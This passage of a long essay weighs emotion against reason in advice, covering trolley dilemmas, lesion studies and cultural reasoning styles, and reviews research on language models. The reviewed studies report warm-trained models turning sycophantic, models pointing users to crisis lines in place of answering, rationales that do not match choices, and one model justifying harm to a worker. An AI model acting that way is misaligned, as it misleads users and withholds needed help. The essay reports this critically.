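Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, accepts that empathy sometimes makes people partial and unfair, but regards it as a virtue rather than a fixed trait, which would make the remedy better empathy. Partiality is also not always a fault. A health ministry should count eight children as more than one, but the man is deciding about his own mother, and most people would think less of him if she mattered no more to him than a stranger. Bloom would replace empathy with compassion, which Hume would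 have called a calm passion. Bloom's evidence is a good reason to limit empathy, but it gives little support to an adviser with no concern for anyone.

The philosopher Peter Singer wants to discard more. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, he starts from two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of switching the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person to save five.

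Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means. In one variant, however, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of a large man lying on it will stop the trolley. Switching the trolley uses him as a means too, and most people still approve.

The psychologist Joshua Greene tried to explain the reactions instead of justifying them. He and his colleagues scanned people judging such cases and found that brain areas neuroscientists connect with emotion were more active for "personal" harms like pushing than for "impersonal" ones like throwing a switch. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, which Greene attributed to the time needed to overcome an emotional response. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues weakened this timing evidence in 2009, when they reanalysed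 the data and found that a few scenarios, which almost everyone quickly rejected, had produced the difference.

Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could be violent only at close quarters, so they evolved strong reactions to pushing and hitting but none to flipping switches. He argues that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so our different reactions give us no reason to treat the cases differently. He concludes that we should push, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five. Greene draws a more moderate lesson, comparing emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones.

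Singer's judgment that "one death is a lesser tragedy than five" is also an intuition. He argues that it is a different sort, closer to a rational insight, because evolution gave people no general love of mankind that could explain it. But an evolved reaction can still be correct. People probably evolved to fear heights, and heights are dangerous. The reluctance to push a stranger off a bridge may also reflect something that matters, such as a person's right not to be killed for other people's benefit. Singer himself says that Greene's data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong.

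Kant, Bloom and Singer each replace the priorities of ordinary emotion with others, such as respect for persons or equal concern for everybody. Unemotional advice therefore still reflects a worldview in their accounts, but this is a weaker objection to it, because someone may want the advice for that worldview's impartiality.

### The Iowa gambling task

Some evidence on the second premise comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who kept their intelligence and memory but managed their lives badly. Singer quotes his description of one patient's predicament: "To know, but not to feel." In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes another who spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment, then calmly accepted the one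 Damasio suggested.

Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, the brain stores a link between a situation and the bodily changes that came with it. A similar situation later revives the emotion, usually without repeating the bodily changes. People experience this as a gut feeling. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble forming the link.

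Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa gambling task. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the rules. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 a card and decks C and D pay $50, but some cards also carry penalties. Drawing ten cards from A or B earns $1,000 and loses $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Drawing ten from C or D earns $500 and loses $250, a net gain of $250.

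In 1997 Bechara's team reported results from ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly before reaching for one. The patients did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks. Three of the six eventually described the decks correctly but still chose badly.

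Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this interpretation in 2004. They suspected that healthy players knew more than Bechara's open-ended questions had revealed. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their own questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average wins and losses. Maia and McClelland found that players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. Players also reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it. If so, their choices can be explained without unconscious bodily signals.

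Maia and McClelland tested healthy people, so their results don't explain why the patients did badly. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested that the patients may have had trouble unlearning a preference. In the usual game, the bad decks begin with several large wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people.

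According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, other critics say that healthy players use very different strategies and that it is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices. Defenders reply that these objections do not refute the hypothesis, and that Damasio never claimed that the markers must be unconscious or that they replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a more recent review, rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on feedback from the body. If it is right, Damasio's mechanism is wrong, but the brain could still use emotion without that feedback. The safest conclusion is that these patients sometimes choose badly despite having correct knowledge. The gambling task does not establish that a missing emotion is the reason.

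### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known study of moral judgment in patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage. "Utilitarian" here means favouring whatever produces the most welfare overall. The study compared six such patients with twelve patients who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The six had IQs from 84 to 143 but showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

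Everyone judged 50 scenarios, of which 18 were non-moral, 11 involved impersonal harm and 21 involved personal harm. The groups differed only on the 13 personal scenarios that divided the comparison groups. In one of these, the choice is whether to smother your own baby to save a number of people. The six patients' odds of approving the acts in these 13 scenarios were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. Like almost everyone else, the six patients rejected abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

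Koenigs and colleagues inferred that emotion normally helps to settle conflicts of this kind. They suggested that without it, the patients relied on explicit rules about maximising welfare and not harming people. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, replied that many of the scenarios did not test utilitarian judgment. Five moral philosophers had sorted the scenarios and found that only 48 per cent of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. Kahane and Shackel also doubted that reliance on explicit rules explained the patients' answers, since smothering a baby breaks a familiar rule against harm.

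Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data with the philosophers' classification. In the scenarios that offered a utilitarian option, the six patients chose it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for healthy people and 49 per cent for the other patients. In scenarios that set duty against self-interest, the six approved the selfish act only 6 per cent of the time, about as rarely as the others. The reanalysis answers the objection about classification and makes it unlikely that the patients were simply callous. It doesn't explain why they put the rule about welfare ahead of the rule about harm.

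The effect has appeared in other samples. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse harm, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage do not show this response before endorsing harm.

Patients with ventromedial damage are still a poor model of a purely rational person. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of some money, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. These patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, which costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger, so the damage seems to weaken some emotions and leave others less controlled. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that reduced emotion is too simple an explanation, and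 notes that the dilemmas were hypothetical while the game used real money.

### What lesion studies can show

Brain scans show that emotional areas are active during moral judgment, but the activity could be a result of the judgment. Lesions are better evidence of a cause. If people judge differently after damage to one region, but not after damage elsewhere, that region probably helps to produce normal judgments. The evidence that it does so through emotion is weaker, because the same tissue may also help people remember, control themselves or revise their preferences. With samples of six patients, the size of any effect is also uncertain.

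Patients injured as adults had decades of emotional life in which to learn what other people care about. Singer mentions two patients whose damage occurred in early childhood. They lied, stole and acted violently, without remorse. Two cases prove little, but they fit the possibility that people need emotion to acquire moral priorities and can later apply some of them without it.

No lesion study can show that moral judgments based on emotion are right. In the gambling task, researchers can call a choice bad because the aim is to win money and deck A loses it, but the baby dilemma has no comparable standard for scoring answers. Koenigs and colleagues call the patients' judgments abnormal in the sense that they differ from those of the comparison groups. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the damage removed a prejudice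 or a moral sense.

Further experiments don't break this tie. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did. Few utilitarians would want to call these patients clear-sighted, but their reason would be a moral belief about attempted murder. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and approved the utilitarian options less often. Different injuries can thus move people's judgments in opposite directions, and deciding which group has moved closer to the truth requires a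 moral argument.

### Whether an artificial system needs to feel

Bloom's distinction between kinds of empathy suggests that an AI system could do without feeling. It might predict that the mother would be lonely in the care home, and weigh her loneliness heavily, without being lonely or sorry itself. The patients seem to be evidence against this, since they knew the norms and sometimes the odds but did not always use them well. But their difficulty arises in human brains, where feeling may connect knowledge to choice. A simple program that kept a running average for each deck would soon settle on C and D without any equivalent of sweating. Its programmer would have given it the aim of winning money and a rule for acting on the averages.

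Philosophers who stress the importance of emotion can accept much of this. Nussbaum thinks that an emotion concerns what matters to the person's own life, though it need not involve any particular bodily sensation. A chatbot that correctly represents the mother's loss has not lost anything itself. Jaggar attributes emotions only to "whole persons" who take part in social life. On either account, a chatbot could know a great deal about grief without grieving, and for many questions that knowledge would be enough.

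A system that only represents feelings depends on other people to have them and express them. It can learn from texts that people with dementia often find a move frightening, but someone has to tell it that this woman is calm only when she can see her own street. If her dementia prevents her from saying so, the chatbot must rely on her son, who may not have noticed. This puts it at a disadvantage to a good nurse, who might become uneasy at the bedside and start asking questions. The disadvantage is smaller compared with a distant relative, who also relies on other people's reports.

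The man could ask the chatbot to disregard his embarrassment in front of the relatives, examine his guilt, and consider how his mother would feel, instead of telling it to leave feelings out.

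## How emotional tone affects language models and their users

A chatbot could in principle speak gently to the man and still give him the same facts about care homes. But people often soften bad news to spare a friend's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. A model trained to sound kind might therefore become less truthful, which would give the man a practical reason to prefer a cold adviser.

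### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They instructed it to validate users' feelings, reassure them and sound like a trusted friend, according to an earlier version of the article, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

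Both versions answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
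|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Researchers call agreeing with a user's mistaken opinions sycophancy. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 9 points on every test, so the higher figures presumably describe particular models and conditions.

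With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

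These results support the man's request for a cold adviser, but the instructions asked for more than a kind tone. A model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs, though a good doctor can validate feelings alone. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same drawback. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

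### Whether warmth is to blame

The cold replies were also shorter and more direct, so they don't show how the same conversations would have affected the models with their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on nearly ten times as many conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either set. A Qwen model's accuracy fell from 82 to 73 per cent with the original replies, but only to 76 per cent with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the decline came from the conversations themselves. Long, casual chats are unlike exam questions, so training on them can make a model worse at exams whatever the tone.

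This weakens the case against warmth, but the two experiments are compatible. Shi and colleagues trained only small models. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models for their cold comparison, and these mostly kept their accuracy. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining, while larger ones may lose it mainly from retraining for warmth. Training a large model on the untouched replies would be a better test.

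Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that indiscriminate warmth does have a drawback. They collected 4,803 prompts that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, first warmly and then in a tone that suited the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when a user might just want agreement, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Training on the warm answers left most scores nearly unchanged this time, but honesty scores fell in all three models on a 125-question test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states.

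| Honesty score (per cent) | Before training | All replies warm | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Both sets of replies answered the same prompts, so their tone most likely explains the difference between the last two columns. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warm training also makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. They try to prevent this by pairing disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies.

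A user can vary the tone too. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything cut its score on trivia questions from 73 to 62 per cent. It scored best when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The man could ask for plain figures about falls and a gentler discussion of his guilt. He should still not expect the chatbot to contradict him, because even with the best instructions GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89 per cent of the time on a test designed to provoke it.

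### Emotion in the user's message

An adviser can also be too sensitive to the mood of the person asking. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used 4,678 disputed cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 added a positive feeling to one copy of each case and a negative feeling to another. For example, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

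Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from the most sensitive model, a small one from Qwen, rose by 1.21 points and fell by 1.15 on average, while those from GPT-5.1 rose by only 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Some feelings had the opposite effect from the rest of their group. Remorse made acts seem more acceptable, perhaps because it suggests the person knows they did wrong, and relief made them seem less acceptable.

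Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers added the same feeling to all four claims in a group. The worst result came from a small Llama model, which rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of groups when the added feeling was negative. GPT-5.1 did so in 3 or 4 per cent.

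Four people rated 100 of the Reddit cases. Their average was 3.82 for the original cases, 4.02 with a positive feeling and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not penalise negative feelings as most of the models did. Four raters are too few to represent people in general, and they differed widely. Each also rated all three versions, so they may have noticed that only the feeling had changed and tried to be consistent. Their average shifts were about as small as GPT-5.1's, which suggests that it is mainly weaker models that differ from people.

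People who want emotion kept out of AI judgments have good evidence here. If the man's mood changes the chatbot's verdict on the same act, the chatbot lacks even the objectivity of a fixed procedure. But the remedy is to ignore only the feelings that are irrelevant to the question, and remorse is relevant to whether to forgive someone.

A model can also withhold information when a user expresses emotion. Shi and colleagues surrounded factual questions with expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation. The untrained Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and it sometimes pointed users to crisis services instead of answering. If the man mentions his despair while asking about his mother's tablets, he may be given a crisis line's number instead of the information he needs. Yet the same emotional wording raised honesty scores for every model they tested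 this way.

### Whether models judge like utilitarians

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized language models on 90 moral dilemmas. In the trolley case with the side track, all ten pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten usually refused to push the stranger, even when told to prioritise minimising harm. Most also refused to kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. By contrast, people who imagine a machine reasoning without feeling often expect it to sacrifice one person to save five, as patients with certain brain injuries are unusually willing to do.

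Across all the dilemmas, nine of the ten models best fitted a ranking that puts avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. This result is weaker evidence than the trolley cases because some rankings are easier to satisfy than others, and Singh and colleagues warn against comparing scores between rankings. They also counted a refusal to answer as a choice to do nothing, which matters for one model that refused 19 per cent of the time.

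Singh and colleagues think safety training explains the pattern. Developers penalise answers that look harmful, and "push him" looks more harmful than "pull the lever". A model can therefore seem principled without applying any principle consistently. One model was told to put human safety before robot safety, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots and justified this as putting human life first.

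Such explanations are a poor guide to a model's ethics. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify the reasoning in more than 600 answers that 13 other models gave to six dilemmas. It placed 86 per cent of the answers at the two highest stages of a scale of moral development, where people appeal to abstract principles. Only about 20 per cent of human reasoning reaches those stages. The models used much the same elevated language for every dilemma, and some chose actions that did not match their stated reasons.

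Models also change their judgments after discussion. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models each rated moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them for six rounds in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After discussion, all six rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of many, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the pooled models, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80 per cent. Discussion made no significant difference in dilemmas where the harm was indirect.

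Groups of people also become more utilitarian, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research found that human groups pay more attention to consequences, whereas the groups of models either gave less weight to moral rules or treated strangers and friends more equally. A hospital that replaced one AI adviser with a panel of three copies might therefore get different moral advice without anyone having decided to change its values, and neither set-up would be purely logical.

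### The replacement of GPT-4o

In early August 2025 OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company presented this as an upgrade. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with that hashtag from the following days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and some did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others had lost a tool they had spent months learning to use. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't.

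Many also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Lai considers the loss of choice a key reason private complaints became a campaign about users' rights, although the data show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, all on one platform and in English, so we can't infer from them how most users felt.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and the company brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, about six months after bringing it back, and users protested again that the newer models had lost their empathy.

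*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint by running scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm with GPT-4o and two later models. An automated judge gave each of the 2,100 replies scores out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the danger, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

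The change users reported may still have been real. Keeman and Keeman told every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how the models behaved without that instruction. They also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, and their scripted conversations could not reproduce months of shared history. Their results suggest that users might miss the way a model spoke to them without knowing how badly it handled emergencies.

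### Respecting the attachment or reducing it

One reading of the case is that OpenAI owed these users more respect. Their loss was real whether or not GPT-4o had felt anything for them, and adults are normally free to decide what comforts them. The company had also encouraged the bond, since it trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked only to be able to choose the earlier model again. On this view, a company that withdraws a model should give notice, have a replacement ready, and leave people some choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that users discussed these same arrangements.

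On the other reading, the attachment was itself harmful, and OpenAI was right to reduce it. Warm models are most likely to mislead sad people, who may also be the most drawn to them. OpenAI had already reversed one update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. Keeman and Keeman report a researcher's warning that people can come to oppose the retirement of a model tuned to their emotions, which would make an unsafe model hard to withdraw. A company that profits from users' attachment is also poorly placed to judge whether it is good for them.

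The readings disagree about whether attached users were better off, which the protest posts are not enough to settle. They also disagree about how much a person's own choice should count if it puts them at risk, which is a question of values. But even someone who regards attachment to GPT-4o as harmful can still object to its overnight removal, just as a doctor who thinks a patient relies too heavily on a sedative will usually reduce the dose gradually. Choosing the less emotional model would also have been a value judgment by OpenAI, since that choice favours some users' interests over others'.

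### What people want from an assistant

Surveys and experiments from 2026 suggest that people do not mainly look to AI for comfort. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who wanted advice reported which kinds of support mattered to them. They looked to someone close to them more than to an AI system for understanding and for recognition of their strengths.

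What people enjoy can differ from what they say they want. In the same research, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI system. Those who used the sycophantic one felt better understood, more appreciated and more certain of what to do next, but did not rate its practical advice significantly higher. The researchers also found that, over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

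According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), emotional support from AI is better only for people who chose to get it from AI, but it changes preferences even among people who did not. The choice isn't always free. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are isolated or afraid that a friend will judge them.

Given these findings, users' approval is an unreliable standard for training. If a company trains its chatbot to give the answers people like best, the man may become more certain about the care home without learning anything more about it.

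## Whether ideals of good reasoning differ between cultures

People judge advice partly by what they consider good reasoning. Suppose the man with the care-home question has one aunt in Seoul and another in Chicago, and tells both that he ignored his misgivings and followed the chatbot's logical advice. Psychologists have found some reason to expect the aunt in Chicago to approve more, but the evidence is weaker than popular accounts of "Eastern" and "Western" thinking suggest.

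Cultural differences in reasoning raise three separate questions: whether people in different cultures reason differently, whether they value different ways of reasoning, and whether either difference affects which arguments are valid. A person can value logic but reason poorly, so answering one question doesn't settle the others.

### Rules and resemblance

*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes formal reasoning, which applies rules, from intuitive reasoning, which relies on experience and resemblance. It gives the example of the Pope, who is a bachelor by definition because he is an unmarried adult man, but who does not resemble the men the word brings to mind. Psychologists link formal reasoning to an analytic style of thought, which works by rules and categories, and intuitive reasoning to a holistic style,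 which works by context and relationships. The study compared European American students, Asian American students, and Chinese and Korean students who had grown up in East Asia, using tasks in which the two kinds of reasoning led to different answers.

In the first task, students sorted cartoon animals by planet. An animal came from Venus if it had at least three of five listed features, and otherwise from Saturn. After practising on ten animals, the students sorted new ones, half of which closely resembled a practice animal from the other planet. East Asian students made more mistakes on these misleading animals than either group of Americans. The groups did equally well when the rule and the resemblance pointed to the same planet, and also when other students learned the categories from examples alone.

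The second task used drawings, such as flowers and houses. A target drawing shared one feature with every drawing in one group but looked more like the other group overall. When the researchers asked which group the target belonged to, students from all three backgrounds mostly followed the single feature, contrary to prediction. When asked which group it was most similar to, European Americans followed the single feature 69 per cent of the time, Asian Americans 46 per cent and East Asians 41 per cent. Neither answer is wrong, since "similar" can refer to a shared feature or to overall resemblance. Each figure comes from only 18 people.

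In the third task, students rated how convincing they found short arguments. Two of the arguments shared the premise "All birds have ulnar arteries." The conclusion was that all eagles have them in one, and that all penguins have them in the other. Both conclusions follow, because eagles and penguins are birds. In the first half of the questionnaire, Korean students found arguments about typical examples, such as eagles, more convincing than arguments about atypical ones, such as penguins, while European Americans rated the two kinds about equally. Once students had seen both kinds, all the groups favoured the typical examples to the same extent.

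In the last task, the researchers asked 87 American and 99 Korean students directly whether conclusions followed logically. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is a valid argument, but people often reject such arguments because they don't believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. The Koreans showed more of it than the Americans for valid arguments, but not for invalid ones. They were no worse at logic when the arguments used letters and unfamiliar words. On these, the percentage of valid arguments accepted minus the percentage of invalid ones accepted was 48.5 for the Koreans and 45.1 for the Americans, which is not a significant difference.

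Norenzayan and colleagues conclude that all the groups could use both approaches but differed in which they preferred when the two conflicted. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but several of their predictions failed, and all the participants were university students.

### Responses to contradiction

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), Peng and Nisbett studied how people respond to claims that seem to conflict. They expected Americans to decide which claim was right and Chinese people to look for some truth in both, a habit they call dialectical thinking.

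In one study, 34 American and 32 Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan read about mothers whose grown daughters were rejecting their values, then explained in writing how this had happened and what the families should do. About 72 per cent of the Chinese answers considered both sides and looked for a compromise, compared with 26 per cent of the American ones. Most Americans blamed only one side. If the man and his sister asked for help with their quarrel, some families might think it clear-headed to declare one of them right, while others might find that clumsy.

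The same students chose between two arguments against Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster. One was Galileo's. If a light object is tied beneath a heavy one, the pair weighs more than the heavy object alone, so on Aristotle's view it should fall faster. But the light object should also slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall both faster and slower than the heavy object alone, which is absurd. The other argument was that Aristotle had ignored wind and other surrounding conditions. There was also a pair of arguments about the existence of God, and each student made four choices in all. On average, the Chinese students chose the argument from context 2.2 times out of four and the Americans 1.6 times, so neither group was close to unanimous.

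Peng and Nisbett then showed 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing brief reports of scientific findings. Some saw one finding on each topic, and others saw two that seemed to conflict. Americans who saw both rated the more plausible finding as more believable than Americans who saw it alone. Chinese students who saw both rated the more plausible finding lower, and the less plausible one higher, than Chinese students who saw only one. Peng and Nisbett consider both groups mistaken, because contrary evidence should not make anyone more confident and a weak claim should not become more believable when a stronger one contradicts it.

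The two reports in each pair could both be true. In one pair, the first report claimed that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying relationships, and the second that adolescents with weaker family ties are more mature. Peng and Nisbett chose such pairs to leave room for compromise, so the experiment doesn't show that Chinese students would accept a statement together with its denial.

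### Whether the differences are reliable

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing some of these results. Peng and Nisbett had also reported that Chinese students liked proverbs with a built-in contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", more than Americans did, even when the proverbs were Yiddish and so unfamiliar to both groups. Friedman, Chen and Vaid (2006), in *Proverb preferences across cultures*, suspected that some of the proverbs were better phrased than others. They did not find the difference when they used proverbs matched for pleasing wording.

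In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Mercier and colleagues revisited two of the other experiments and added a new one, using Chinese and French participants. The two groups behaved similarly. A defender of the original theory could reply that French people differ from Americans, or that Chinese students had changed since the 1990s. Either may be true, but both would narrow the theory from a claim about East and West to one about particular students at a particular time.

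The result on belief bias is also disputed. Unsworth and Medin (2005) reanalysed it and argued that it did not establish a cultural difference. Norenzayan and colleagues had reported that Koreans answered "yes" less often to every kind of argument, which makes the groups' answers harder to compare. They also urged caution about each finding on its own and relied on the agreement between four different tasks. That was sensible, but the same few research groups ran most of the early studies, mainly on students. Some differences in habit probably exist, but they may not be large.

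### What people admire

People who reason in much the same way might still respect different kinds of reasoner. Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *Which should you use, intuition or logic?*, asked 58 Korean and 76 American students to rank ten traits by how much each helps a person succeed, once for work and once for relations with family and friends. The traits included "logical" and "intuitive", along with others such as "punctual" and "ambitious".

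| Average rank (1 = most important) | Intuitive | Logical |
|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 6.20 | 7.10 |
| Americans | 6.49 | 6.18 |

The Koreans ranked intuition significantly higher than logic, while the small American preference for logic could easily be due to chance. Neither group put either trait in the top half of the list. Both groups gave intuition more weight, relative to logic, with family and friends than at work. The man's question is about his mother, so even his aunt in Chicago may not think it calls mainly for logic.

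Buchtel and Norenzayan used rankings because ratings can mislead. Japanese people give lower ratings than Americans when asked how strongly they value respect for parents, apparently because they compare themselves with other Japanese people. Ranking instead makes people compare the traits with each other.

The second study tested how people judge someone who acts on intuition. The participants were 80 students in Canada, 47 of European descent and 33 of East Asian descent who did not speak English at home. In one story, a bank requires managers to hire on experience, references and test results. A manager interviews two strong candidates and has a feeling that the less experienced one would be better. Half the students read that the manager followed the feeling, and half that the manager followed the rule. Students of East Asian descent considered the manager who followed the feeling more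 reasonable, wiser and more competent than the one who followed the rule. Students of European descent showed no reliable preference.

In both studies, the cultural difference came mostly from East Asians who favoured intuition. Westerners did not show the strong preference for logic often attributed to them. The samples were small, with about 40 students judging each kind of manager. The manager who trusted a feeling also broke a company rule, so the students may have been judging obedience as well as reasoning.

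Buchtel and Norenzayan add that comparing averages ignores the variety within each group, that cultures change, and that their studies can't identify which part of a culture causes the differences they found. People everywhere may trust intuition more in dealings with other people, and the East Asian students may have seen hiring as more of a personal matter. In that case the two groups would share an ideal of reasoning but view the workplace differently.

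### Rational and reasonable

People within one culture also hold more than one ideal of good reasoning. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked North Americans to describe people who behave rationally and people who behave reasonably. Participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but they more often called rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people fair, honest and kind.

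The researchers found the same contrast in written language. They judged that 40 per cent of the hundred nouns that most often follow "reasonable" in English-language news concerned circumstances or other people, compared with 4 per cent of the hundred that most often follow "rational". Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts showed a similar pattern.

The contrast between "reasonable" and "rational" also affects how people expect others to act. In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable person to share more than a rational one. The researchers found the same result in Pakistan, where they tested bankers, street merchants and villagers who live mainly by barter. The gap was clearest among the merchants and villagers, but too small to be statistically reliable among the bankers. More educated participants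 were less likely to expect extra generosity from a reasonable person. The distinction therefore doesn't seem to depend on Western schooling.

Participants also tended to want a rational agent to act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes, and a reasonable one to act for the other side. The man may want pure logic from the chatbot for a similar reason, and he would probably prefer his sister's adviser to be more accommodating.

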